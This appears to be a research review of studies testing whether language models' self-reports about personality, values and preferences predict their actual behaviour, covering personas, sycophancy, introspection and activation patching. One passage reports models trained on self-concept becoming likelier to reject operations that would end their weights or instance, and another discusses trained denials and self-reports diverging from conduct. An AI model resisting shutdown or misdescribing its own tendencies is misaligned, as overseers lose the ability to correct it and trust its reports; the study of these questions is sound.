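For most models, the share of associations that ran in the same direction as in humans was close to chance. It was 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B's confidence interval excluded 50%. If all 12 models were at chance, at least one interval would still lie entirely above 50% about a quarter of the time.

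The design also makes it hard for a stable self-report to predict anything. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each model and task, using runs that differed in temperature, system prompt and random seed. If an agreeable model rates its agreeableness at 4.5 in every run, its self-report is accurate, but the regression has no variation to relate to its behaviour. Scores do vary between runs, but Kocielnik and colleagues' results showed that this is mostly noise. The result is therefore good evidence that small changes in a model's self-reported profile don't predict changes in its behaviour, but weaker evidence that the profile is wrong.

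A persona, a character description in the prompt, avoids this problem by changing the profile on purpose. Han and colleagues gave the models an agreeable persona and measured sycophancy, then gave them a self-regulating persona and measured risk-taking in the card game. They tested whether the scores predicted the persona's presence. For the agreeable persona, an increase of one standard deviation in self-rating multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 50, with the other traits held constant. The same increase in sycophancy score multiplied the odds by only 1.03.

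These figures show how easy the persona was to detect, not how far it moved each score. A persona that raised every self-rating by only a tenth of a point would be very easy to detect if there were almost no noise. *The Personality Illusion* tested three ways of writing the personas, and at least one affected behaviour, with the odds ratio for sycophancy reaching about 1.4. The paper's summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, describes the effect on conduct as "much weaker" than the effect on self-reports, which fits these results better than "no effect" would.

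Shared wording may explain part of the difference. The researchers built the personas from keywords for each trait. If a persona includes the word "kind" and a questionnaire asks whether the model is kind, the model can find the answer in its prompt. The moral dilemmas contain no such hint, and a kind person can keep a moral judgement when someone disagrees. Describing the personas through examples, without any trait words, would make the comparison between the two measurements fairer.

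### Scenarios on which people disagree

When everyone agrees on the right answer, a model's behaviour mostly shows whether it can identify that answer. Suppose a model reports that it recommends seeing things from the other person's side, and a user asks it what to do about a friend who wants to drive home drunk. Any sensible assistant will tell the user to take the friend's keys, whatever it reported about empathy. Counting this advice as a mismatch would make an accurate self-report look wrong.

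*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* avoids this by using human answers to filter the scenarios. Ten people chose the better action in each scenario, and the main comparison with self-reports includes only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of them agreed. Like the generic control in *Strangers to Themselves*, this filter removes cases in which we could predict the behaviour without knowing anything about the particular model. It should therefore have strengthened the relation between self-reports and behaviour. The relation was weaker when the researchers included all the scenarios, but it was poor even with the filter.

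Impulsiveness showed the clearest mismatch. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of the seven-point scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This comparison is rough because a rating of 4 is not necessarily equivalent to a rate of 50%. Making the impulsive options slightly more attractive would raise every model's rate without any change in the models. As a partial reference, people preferred the impulsive action about 42% of the time across all the scenarios, including those with high agreement.

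Models can be compared with one another even if the self-report and behaviour scales don't match. If self-reports were informative, the models that rated themselves most impulsive should have recommended the most impulsive actions, but the two rankings often disagreed. However, the models may have differed little in behaviour, leaving little to predict. In a group of ten models from different families, an average of at least 83% chose the same action, even in scenarios that divided people evenly. If each model had chosen by coin toss, the average would have been about 62%.

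Within single models, the relation between self-report and advice was sometimes even negative. The researchers caution against interpreting this as a stable inverse relation and treat it as further evidence that self-reports don't predict advice. That is the safer conclusion, because only some of the 155 statements belong to each trait and fewer scenarios remained after the filter.

The study also measured behaviour through advice that models gave when told to choose one action. Without that instruction, most models presented both options as possible. The findings therefore apply to a user who insists on a clear answer, and a model that usually hedges might never give its "impulsive" advice otherwise. In a blog post, also titled *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, the researchers say their results suggest "potential limitations" in self-reports, but they don't aim to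 settle whether questionnaires are valid.

### A questionnaire written for language models

A human questionnaire may fail because the traits it measures don't fit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests this explanation with 300 items written for model behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time. Of the items, 240 were statements to rate, and 100 of those statements formed five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

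The models' self-descriptions were very stable. On every scale, scores from the first 15 runs correlated with those from the last 15 at 0.965 or higher. But the self-descriptions rarely matched people's ratings of the models' replies to 20 ordinary requests. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while human raters found it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but the raters found it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, so noisy ratings are unlikely to explain these mismatches.

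Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-reports and human ratings, but self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote. The table shows how three measures of verbosity correlated with features of the replies.

| Feature of the replies | Self-report | Human ratings | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
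| Disclaimers | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Offers of further help | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The two verbosity results are compatible because neither the questionnaire nor the human raters measured length directly. One questionnaire item asks whether the model gives "more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and the raters judged whether a reply "provided more information than what was asked for". A 900-word reply to a request for a detailed travel plan isn't verbose in this sense, but a two-sentence answer followed by a disclaimer and an offer to continue may be. This fits the self-report column, where the correlation is highest for offers of further help and lowest for word count.

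The exception is uncertain. With 25 models, the 95% interval for the 0.40 correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The difference between 0.40 and 0.12 isn't statistically significant either (*p* ≈ 0.2). A second analysis compared the models separately on each of the 20 requests and found a small but significant average correlation of 0.22. Together, the results suggest that models' self-reports may contain a little information about how much unrequested material they add, but not about how long their replies are.

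Some items described a situation instead of making a statement, and asked the model which of four replies it would be most likely to give. For the same tendencies, these answers and the ratings of statements ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Both are self-reports, so some of the gap between self-report and behaviour may come from the difference in answer format, like the gap Hung found between ways of measuring preferences.

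### When a model judge agrees with a self-report

Models' self-reports of responsiveness, which covers adapting to users and engaging with what they need, correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of three language-model judges, but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. A researcher who used only the language-model judges could have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well.

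Self-reports and ratings of behaviour can agree because the model and the judge have learned a similar standard. No model rated its own replies, but developers train many assistants towards a similar idea of helpfulness. A model that has learned this idea particularly well will describe itself in those terms, and a judge with similar training will recognise the same qualities in its replies. The ratings will then agree even if people reading the replies care about something else. Adding more judges doesn't help if they all share that standard.

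Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't seem to explain the correlation between self-reports and judges, which rose to 0.67 after the analysis controlled for them. More subtle features of style or content could still be responsible.

Human ratings were also noisier, because people rated 300 replies while the judges rated all 2,500. Correcting for noise raises the correlation between self-reports and human ratings from 0.18 to 0.26, still well below the 0.53 for the judges' ratings. The difference between the two original correlations is just significant (*p* = 0.04), but this was a single test, uncorrected for the number of scales. A stricter test is whether one underlying quality could explain all three measurements. If so, self-reports and human ratings should correlate at about 0.31 or more, which is 0.53 multiplied by the 0.59 correlation between judges and people. The observed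 0.18 is lower, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. The study therefore treats a shared standard as only a possible cause.

The questionnaire's scoring suggests another explanation. Disagreeing with any of the 29 responsiveness items raises a model's score. Agreeing with "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification" lowers it, and so does agreeing with an item about following instructions exactly. A model that tends to agree with statements about itself will therefore score low on responsiveness and high on verbosity, where agreement raises the score. Gemma 3 27B scored lowest on responsiveness and highest on verbosity. If more capable models agree less readily and also write replies that judges like, the 0.53 could appear without any self-knowledge.

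An earlier version of the analysis combined items without reversing those that ran the opposite way, and its guardedness score correlated at −0.42 with the correct one. Fixing the scoring removed a positive correlation between self-reported and observed guardedness and weakened the evidence that self-reports and judges share something that people don't.

### Deciding, advising and carrying out a task

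Even a perfect questionnaire couldn't give one accurate figure for a tendency that changes with the model's role. *Your LLM, Your Style* measures 20 patterns of behaviour in four settings, or "registers": making a choice in the first person, giving everyday advice, advising on a task and carrying out a task. In one first-person scenario, six bags of shopping are mixed up in a kitchen, and the model chooses whether to sort everything or leave it in the bags and find things as needed. The researchers made both options sound reasonable so that a model couldn't simply pick the respectable one.

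The study covers nine older open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. The average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and behaviour combines all four registers and is hard to compare with chance. The largest gaps are easier to interpret, and one in five combinations of model and pattern had a gap of at least 40 points.

The largest average gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, where the models often reported more impulsiveness than they showed. This is the reverse of the Google result. The two studies used different models and questions, and Google's measure of impulsiveness also covers quick decisions and a focus on the present. Still, an evaluator can't correct a self-report by assuming that models always understate their impulsiveness.

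Behaviour was consistent within a register but less so between registers. A model's profiles from two halves of the scenarios for one register correlated at 0.93 on average. Profiles from different registers correlated at 0.76 on average, with the two kinds of advice the most similar, at 0.89, and first-person choices and task work at only 0.63. Noise can't explain most of the drop between registers, because the correlations within a register are so high.

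The size of the change is harder to judge. For a typical pattern, a model's highest and lowest rates across the four registers were 23.4 points apart, but each rate is based on only 40 scenarios. If each register's scenarios were an independent sample, a model with a true rate of 30% in every register would show a range of about 15 points by chance. The profiles do change, but a good part of the 23.4 points could be noise.

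Questionnaires usually ask what "I" tend to do, so a model's answers might match its first-person choices better than its behaviour on tasks. Scoring the self-reports against each separately would test this. It would also help companies that use models to carry out tasks, since they have little use for a questionnaire that predicts only what a model says it would choose for itself.

### Were the questionnaires too broad?

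A defender of self-reports could reply that general questionnaires predict single behaviours poorly in people too. According to a review cited in *Your LLM, Your Style*, people's self-reports correlate at only about 0 to 0.20 with behavioural measures of the same trait, such as self-control. By that standard, a low correlation in a model isn't evidence of a defect specific to models.

The reply is most convincing against *The Personality Illusion*, which compared very broad traits, such as openness and agreeableness, with scores from narrow tasks, such as turning over cards. In the later experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, items that named the behaviour predicted it better than the Big Five did. The breadth of the traits doesn't explain why only about half of the significant associations in *The Personality Illusion* had the same direction as in humans, but noise in the self-reports might.

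Trait breadth is a less convincing explanation for the other studies' results. Google's researchers wrote the scenarios from the same statements that the models rated, and averaged behaviour over many scenarios for each trait. *Your LLM, Your Style* compared questionnaire scores with behaviour for 20 fairly narrow patterns rather than five broad traits. If breadth were the main problem, these closer matches should have produced clearly better predictions.

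The 25-model study falls in between. Its items describe specific habits, but only four of the 20 requests were designed to bring out each trait. A request for a dinner recommendation gives a model little chance to be guarded. On the four requests aimed at guardedness, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings rose from −0.14 to 0.35, which supports the reply, but on the four aimed at responsiveness it fell from 0.18 to −0.42. Neither change is reliable, because each correlation uses six to nine ratings per model and the responsiveness ratings on those requests were almost pure noise.

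More specific questions also don't guarantee better answers. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models were poor at predicting how often they would take a particular action in a particular kind of situation. A direct test would keep the behaviour fixed and change only the breadth of the question. For example, in separate conversations, a model could rate its general impulsiveness, rate its tendency to recommend waiting before large purchases, and predict how often it would tell a user to book a holiday before checking their savings. If the predictions improved as the questions narrowed, breadth would be a large part of the problem. If all three failed on scenarios that divide people, a narrower questionnaire wouldn't be enough.

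## What agreement shows about cause

Suppose a model rates light verse above data cleaning and chooses it in separate conversations, and its ratings and choices agree at a rate above the floor. An evaluator can use the rating to predict the model's choices without knowing why the two agree. But whether the rating still predicts them after the next round of training depends on what caused the agreement.

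### Three explanations and their predictions

A model's ratings may match its choices because they draw on the same internal state that drives those choices. Alternatively, training may have shaped the two separately but in similar ways, for example by including many enthusiastic remarks about poetry and, elsewhere, many examples of assistants choosing to write it. Or the model may be describing assistants like itself in general, and happen to be typical. The generic-assistant control tests this last possibility.

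These explanations predict different results if a researcher changes the model's choices without directly changing its reports. For example, the researcher could fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to pick data cleaning over verse, with no ratings in the training data, and then ask for its ratings again.

| Cause of the original agreement | Ratings after the training | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
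| Report and choice draw on the same state | Move towards data cleaning | Stays high |
| Training shaped them separately | Still favour verse | Falls |
| The model describes a typical assistant | Still favour what assistants usually prefer | Falls, unless the new choices are more typical |

The predictions can fail in two ways. Fine-tuning might make the model's character more consistent overall, and the new ratings might come from that character rather than from the state that drives the choices. Fine-tuning might also add a shortcut that changes the choices but not the state that used to drive them. The ratings would then stay the same even if they had depended on that state.

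Blandfort and Pawar found an example of the exception in the last row. They tested models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour. On DiscrimEval, their evaluation of demographic bias, the models' self-reports became more accurate, but so did a forecast based only on other models' behaviour. Fine-tuning had made the models' behaviour more typical, which accounted for part of the improvement in self-reports.

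### Changing the prompt

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a fixed identity would restore the agreement that most of their models lost in separate conversations. They used 30 character descriptions and put the same one in both the questionnaire and task prompts. Self-reports became more consistent between the shared and separate conditions in three-quarters of the model-task combinations, with an average gain of 0.14 in the correlation.

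The descriptions did not restore coherence in any of the 11 models. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations clearly above zero, as they had before, and both were weaker than without the characters. On honesty, the average correlation fell from +0.53 to +0.38. On sycophancy, it rose from −0.07 to +0.09, which was still too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

The shared description should have made agreement easier, but agreement still failed, which suggests that a persona can change what a model says about itself without changing what it does. The personas in *The Personality Illusion* also affected self-ratings much more than behaviour. However, a description of a retired botanist gives a model plenty to say about itself but little reason to turn over more cards. Some of the extra consistency may also come from the temperature, which was 0.2 in every run with a persona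 but as high as 0.9 in runs without one.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan and colleagues tried to make models' choices match their stated values by putting each model's own stated ranking of 16 values in the system prompt and giving it the dilemmas again. This rarely raised the agreement between stated and revealed rankings, and often lowered it. Agreement rose modestly for a few small models, such as Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but consistently fell for the Claude models.

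The number of values may matter. Mahajan and colleagues point out that in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, a ranking in the system prompt improved alignment by about 23% with a set of three values and about 4% with a set of six. A model can easily apply "honesty before helpfulness", but a ranking of 16 values doesn't determine whether one high-ranked value outweighs three middle-ranked ones.

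The result doesn't show which explanation of the earlier agreement is right. A model could have stable preferences and still be bad at applying a written list of them. A useful control would be to give the model a shuffled ranking. If that lowered agreement as much as the model's own ranking did, the list itself was probably a distraction.

### Training one side and testing the other

Training only a model's self-descriptions can change its choices. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training five models to identify with their weights, the running instance, the model family, their goals or their preferences. The training data contained no preferences, intentions or actions. Afterwards, the models were usually more likely to rank the thing they identified with first, to keep it and to reject an operation that would end it. The change was in the predicted direction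 in 72 of 75 comparisons.

When the operation threatened something the models had not learned to identify with, most of the changes were towards accepting the operation, so the models had not simply become more protective of everything. Separate training of reports and choices can't explain these results, because nobody trained the choices. But a model that has learned that it ends when its weights do could infer that it should object to their deletion. The results show that a self-description can guide a choice, but not whether an ordinary self-report draws on the state behind existing choices.

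*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) tested behaviour less related to the training. The models learned to react as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, and their reactions implied a belief, such as that they were capable or incapable. These two versions then answered the same number of questions correctly. When "I don't know" was an option, the version trained on incapable reactions chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both versions could answer.

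Shared wording is unlikely to produce that difference, so a common state probably affected both the belief and the behaviour. That state may be broad, since confidence and giving up on hard problems changed according to whether the trained belief was positive or negative, regardless of its subject. Conformity didn't change at all.

### Do explanations follow a change in behaviour?

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, changed behaviour while keeping the training examples for the reports fixed. Their reports were explanations of what would change an answer, not statements of preference. In the main task, a model answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "Hint: A". It then gets the question and hint again in a separate prompt and has to say how its answer would change without the hint. The experiment had four steps:

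1. Record the original model's answers with and without the hint, and work out the correct explanations, such as "would change to B".
2. Train the model on those explanations, with a penalty for moving its answers away from the original ones.
3. Record its answers again. They drift despite the penalty, so some of the correct explanations are now different.
4. Compare the explanations the model gives with the old and new correct ones.

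When the old explanations conflicted with its current behaviour, the main model, Qwen3-8B, gave explanations that matched its current behaviour in 79% of cases. The figure was 82% for moral judgements that might depend on whether the user is the person in the story, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. A model that had only learned to imitate its training examples should match the old explanations instead. On the hint task, four other models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters also matched their current behaviour more often overall.

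To test whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new explanations. The copy matched 78.5% of them, while the first model matched about 88% of the explanations of its own behaviour. The first model therefore had an advantage that training on the correct answers didn't give the copy.

They also taught a model to answer invented questions about nonsense subjects, without training it to explain those answers. It correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to those questions and 79.8% of its answers to new nonsense questions, while a model that had not seen the nonsense material did no better than chance. This test is similar to the one in the table above, and the reports followed the behaviour, which neither separate training nor a description of typical assistants would predict.

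However, the explanation prompt contains the whole question, so the model can work out its answer again and report it. A prompt that asks how much a model likes light verse contains no particular choice to work out again. The original models, given a few examples, matched only 14–18% of the correct explanations, so they had to learn the skill through training. The experiment therefore shows that training can create this kind of link, but not that the link causes the agreement in ordinary models.

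It is also unclear when explanations follow a change in behaviour. When the penalty in step 2 was zero, behaviour drifted further and the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. In another test, the model's explanations followed its behaviour when at least 70% of the training explanations fitted its current answers, but collapsed at 60%. These results suggested that explanations follow behaviour only if it stays close to the training examples. But faster training moved behaviour further from the examples, and the explanations then matched current behaviour over old behaviour by a wider margin. Guo and colleagues present this as evidence against their own hypothesis.

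### What patching shows

Guo and colleagues also looked for a shared cause inside the model, using activation patching. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Suppose removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not to another. The researcher copies the activations for one token in one layer from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves towards that of the first. With ℓ as the model's score for an output, the effect is

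effect = (ℓ with patch − ℓ of second run) / (ℓ of first run − ℓ of second run).

A patch's effect is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully reproduces the first run's output. The researchers made each patch once while the model was answering and once while it was explaining. Across all positions, the effects on answers and explanations correlated at 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model.

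Both prompts began with the patched text, which contained the question and the hint. These models process each token using only the text before it, so their activations for the shared prefix are the same whether an answer or an explanation comes next. A patch there can easily affect both the answer and the explanation. The original model's low correlation shows that a shared prefix doesn't guarantee a high one. Still, the 0.89 correlation describes how the trained model uses the same text for two purposes, and a test on disjoint surfaces has no shared text.

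In a second analysis, Guo and colleagues compared the explanations with the model's answers when there was no hint. They patched the last ten tokens of each prompt, whose text differed between prompts. The effects were at most about half as large, and they correlated when the patch came from a question where the hint mattered but not in the reverse direction. The researchers have no explanation for this asymmetry.

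### The sceptical case

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, written for a workshop at ICML 2026, argues that accurate self-reports can't show how a model produces them. For any model that answers by reading an internal state, one could in principle build another that gives the same answers with the same frequency using only the prompt. To tell the two apart, a researcher must change the internal state while keeping the prompt fixed, and also change the prompt while keeping the question fixed.

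In the paper's experiment, researchers altered the activations of three open models to make their replies joyful, angry, fearful or calm, and saved the replies. They then asked each model, running normally, to predict what it would say under one of these alterations, such as joy. Without examples in the prompt, its predictions were slightly closer to the joyful replies than to those for another emotion. When the researchers added four examples from the wrong emotion, such as anger, to the prompt, the predictions were closer to the angry replies in all three models. Telling the model which emotion the examples came from largely removed this effect.

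The argument is stronger than the experiment. The model that gave the report was running normally, so there was no joyful state for it to detect and its report could only be a guess. The effect was also modest. In Llama, where it was largest, the wrong examples moved the reports about 14% as far as directly altering the model did. The method would still be useful for studying preferences. A researcher could add other assistants' ratings to the self-report prompt. If the model's ratings moved towards them while its choices on separate prompts stayed the same, the ratings would depend at least partly on the prompt.

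*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. One is privileged access, which means nobody could produce the report equally well from the model's input alone. The other is second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as "I guessed that answer".

Singh and colleagues applied these conditions to earlier studies that had reported introspection. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better. In another, Claude models sometimes noticed when researchers had added a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models and added trials in which the prompt merely said that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and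 Qwen3 32B often reported an alteration in those trials too, and couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart when given both as options. The models may have detected only that something was unusual.

For preferences, the privileged-access condition rules out agreement that anyone could predict from the task descriptions. Second-order computation is harder to test. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeds a threshold. The rule could be accurate without representing anything about itself. An evaluator who only wants a forecast could use such a rule, but it wouldn't support a claim that the model knows its own preferences. For that claim, Singh and colleagues want evidence from inside the model as well as from its answers.

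### Shared computation as a criterion

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, propose such evidence. They count a report as introspection if it is accurate and shares a cause with the behaviour it describes. They trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. The weights each character gave to five features, such as noise and price, were random, so nobody could guess them from common sense. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they had weighted each feature. The researchers never trained the models to make these reports.

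The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, made accurate choices long before it gave accurate reports. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights implied by its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. A researcher who had stopped at 1,000 steps would have concluded that training changes a model's choices without making its reports match them.

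Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of small add-on modules, each pair for a new character. In each pair, the module built on the early version of the model gave inaccurate reports, and the one built on the late version gave accurate reports. The researchers estimated how much each part of a module contributed to the choice and to the report, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for modules that gave accurate reports and 0.08 for those that gave inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means that the same parts matter in the same proportions.

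They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the module on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the module's effect. This is good evidence that the accurate reports and the choices shared a cause.

The method doesn't require anyone to understand the report, which could help when researchers can't check its content. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so it can't classify a single model reliably. In the main comparison, all the accurate modules were on the late version of the model, so some of the difference may come from the version rather than the accuracy. Atkinson and colleagues also compared characters within one model, which is better suited to separating these effects. An accurate module with low similarity might be what they call a "correct confabulator", which gives the right report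 by an unrelated route.

The criterion doesn't meet the stricter standard set by Singh and colleagues. A model could store the fact that Gregor Samsa hates noise and use it for both tasks, much as someone might use what they know about a friend. That shared cause would be enough for the kind of coupling relevant here, but the model would not need to represent anything about its own state. Atkinson and colleagues look for overlap between choosing and reporting, while Singh and colleagues want evidence of a monitoring process that researchers can separate from the one it monitors.

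### When report and choice disagree

Low agreement also has several possible causes, and each needs a different check.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Unstable behaviour | Repeat the choices in new conversations and see whether they agree with one another |
| Mismatched question | Match the target, action, context and time, and see whether agreement rises |
| Trained denial | Teach the model a known preference through choices alone, and see whether it denies having it |
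| No coupling | Rule out the other three, then change the choices and see whether the reports stay the same |

Checking first whether behaviour is stable can save work, because no self-report can predict choices that change from one conversation to the next. In the experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues, this check showed that sycophantic behaviour depended on the questionnaire, whereas every model's implicit-bias behaviour correlated at 0.90 or more between the two conditions.

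A trained denial is harder to recognise, since "As an AI, I don't have preferences" may be true. A researcher could adapt the method of Atkinson and colleagues by training a model to favour quiet hotels, both as itself and as a fictitious character. If the model reports the character's preference correctly but denies having its own, while still choosing quiet hotels as itself, the denial is probably a habit of speech.

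A stable negative relation differs from all four because the report still helps predict the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues found such a relation for implicit bias. It was strongest in the two Claude models, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.95 within one conversation, and weak or absent in three others, including GPT-4o mini. They suggest that safety training changed what models say about bias more than it changed their associations. The evidence for this is limited, because most of the correlation came from the difference between the two versions of the questionnaire.

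Atkinson and colleagues found a less ambiguous case, in which models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose well but tended to report the opposite of what they chose. The preferences were random, so common sense is unlikely to explain the reversal. Training on choices probably affected the reports in some way the researchers couldn't explain. A test for positive agreement alone would record these models as having no coupling between reports and choices. A researcher should therefore set a minimum level for counting either agreement or reversal as coupling, and check any reversal on new choices. If the reversal holds, a company that took the model's reports literally would give it the opposite of what it chooses.
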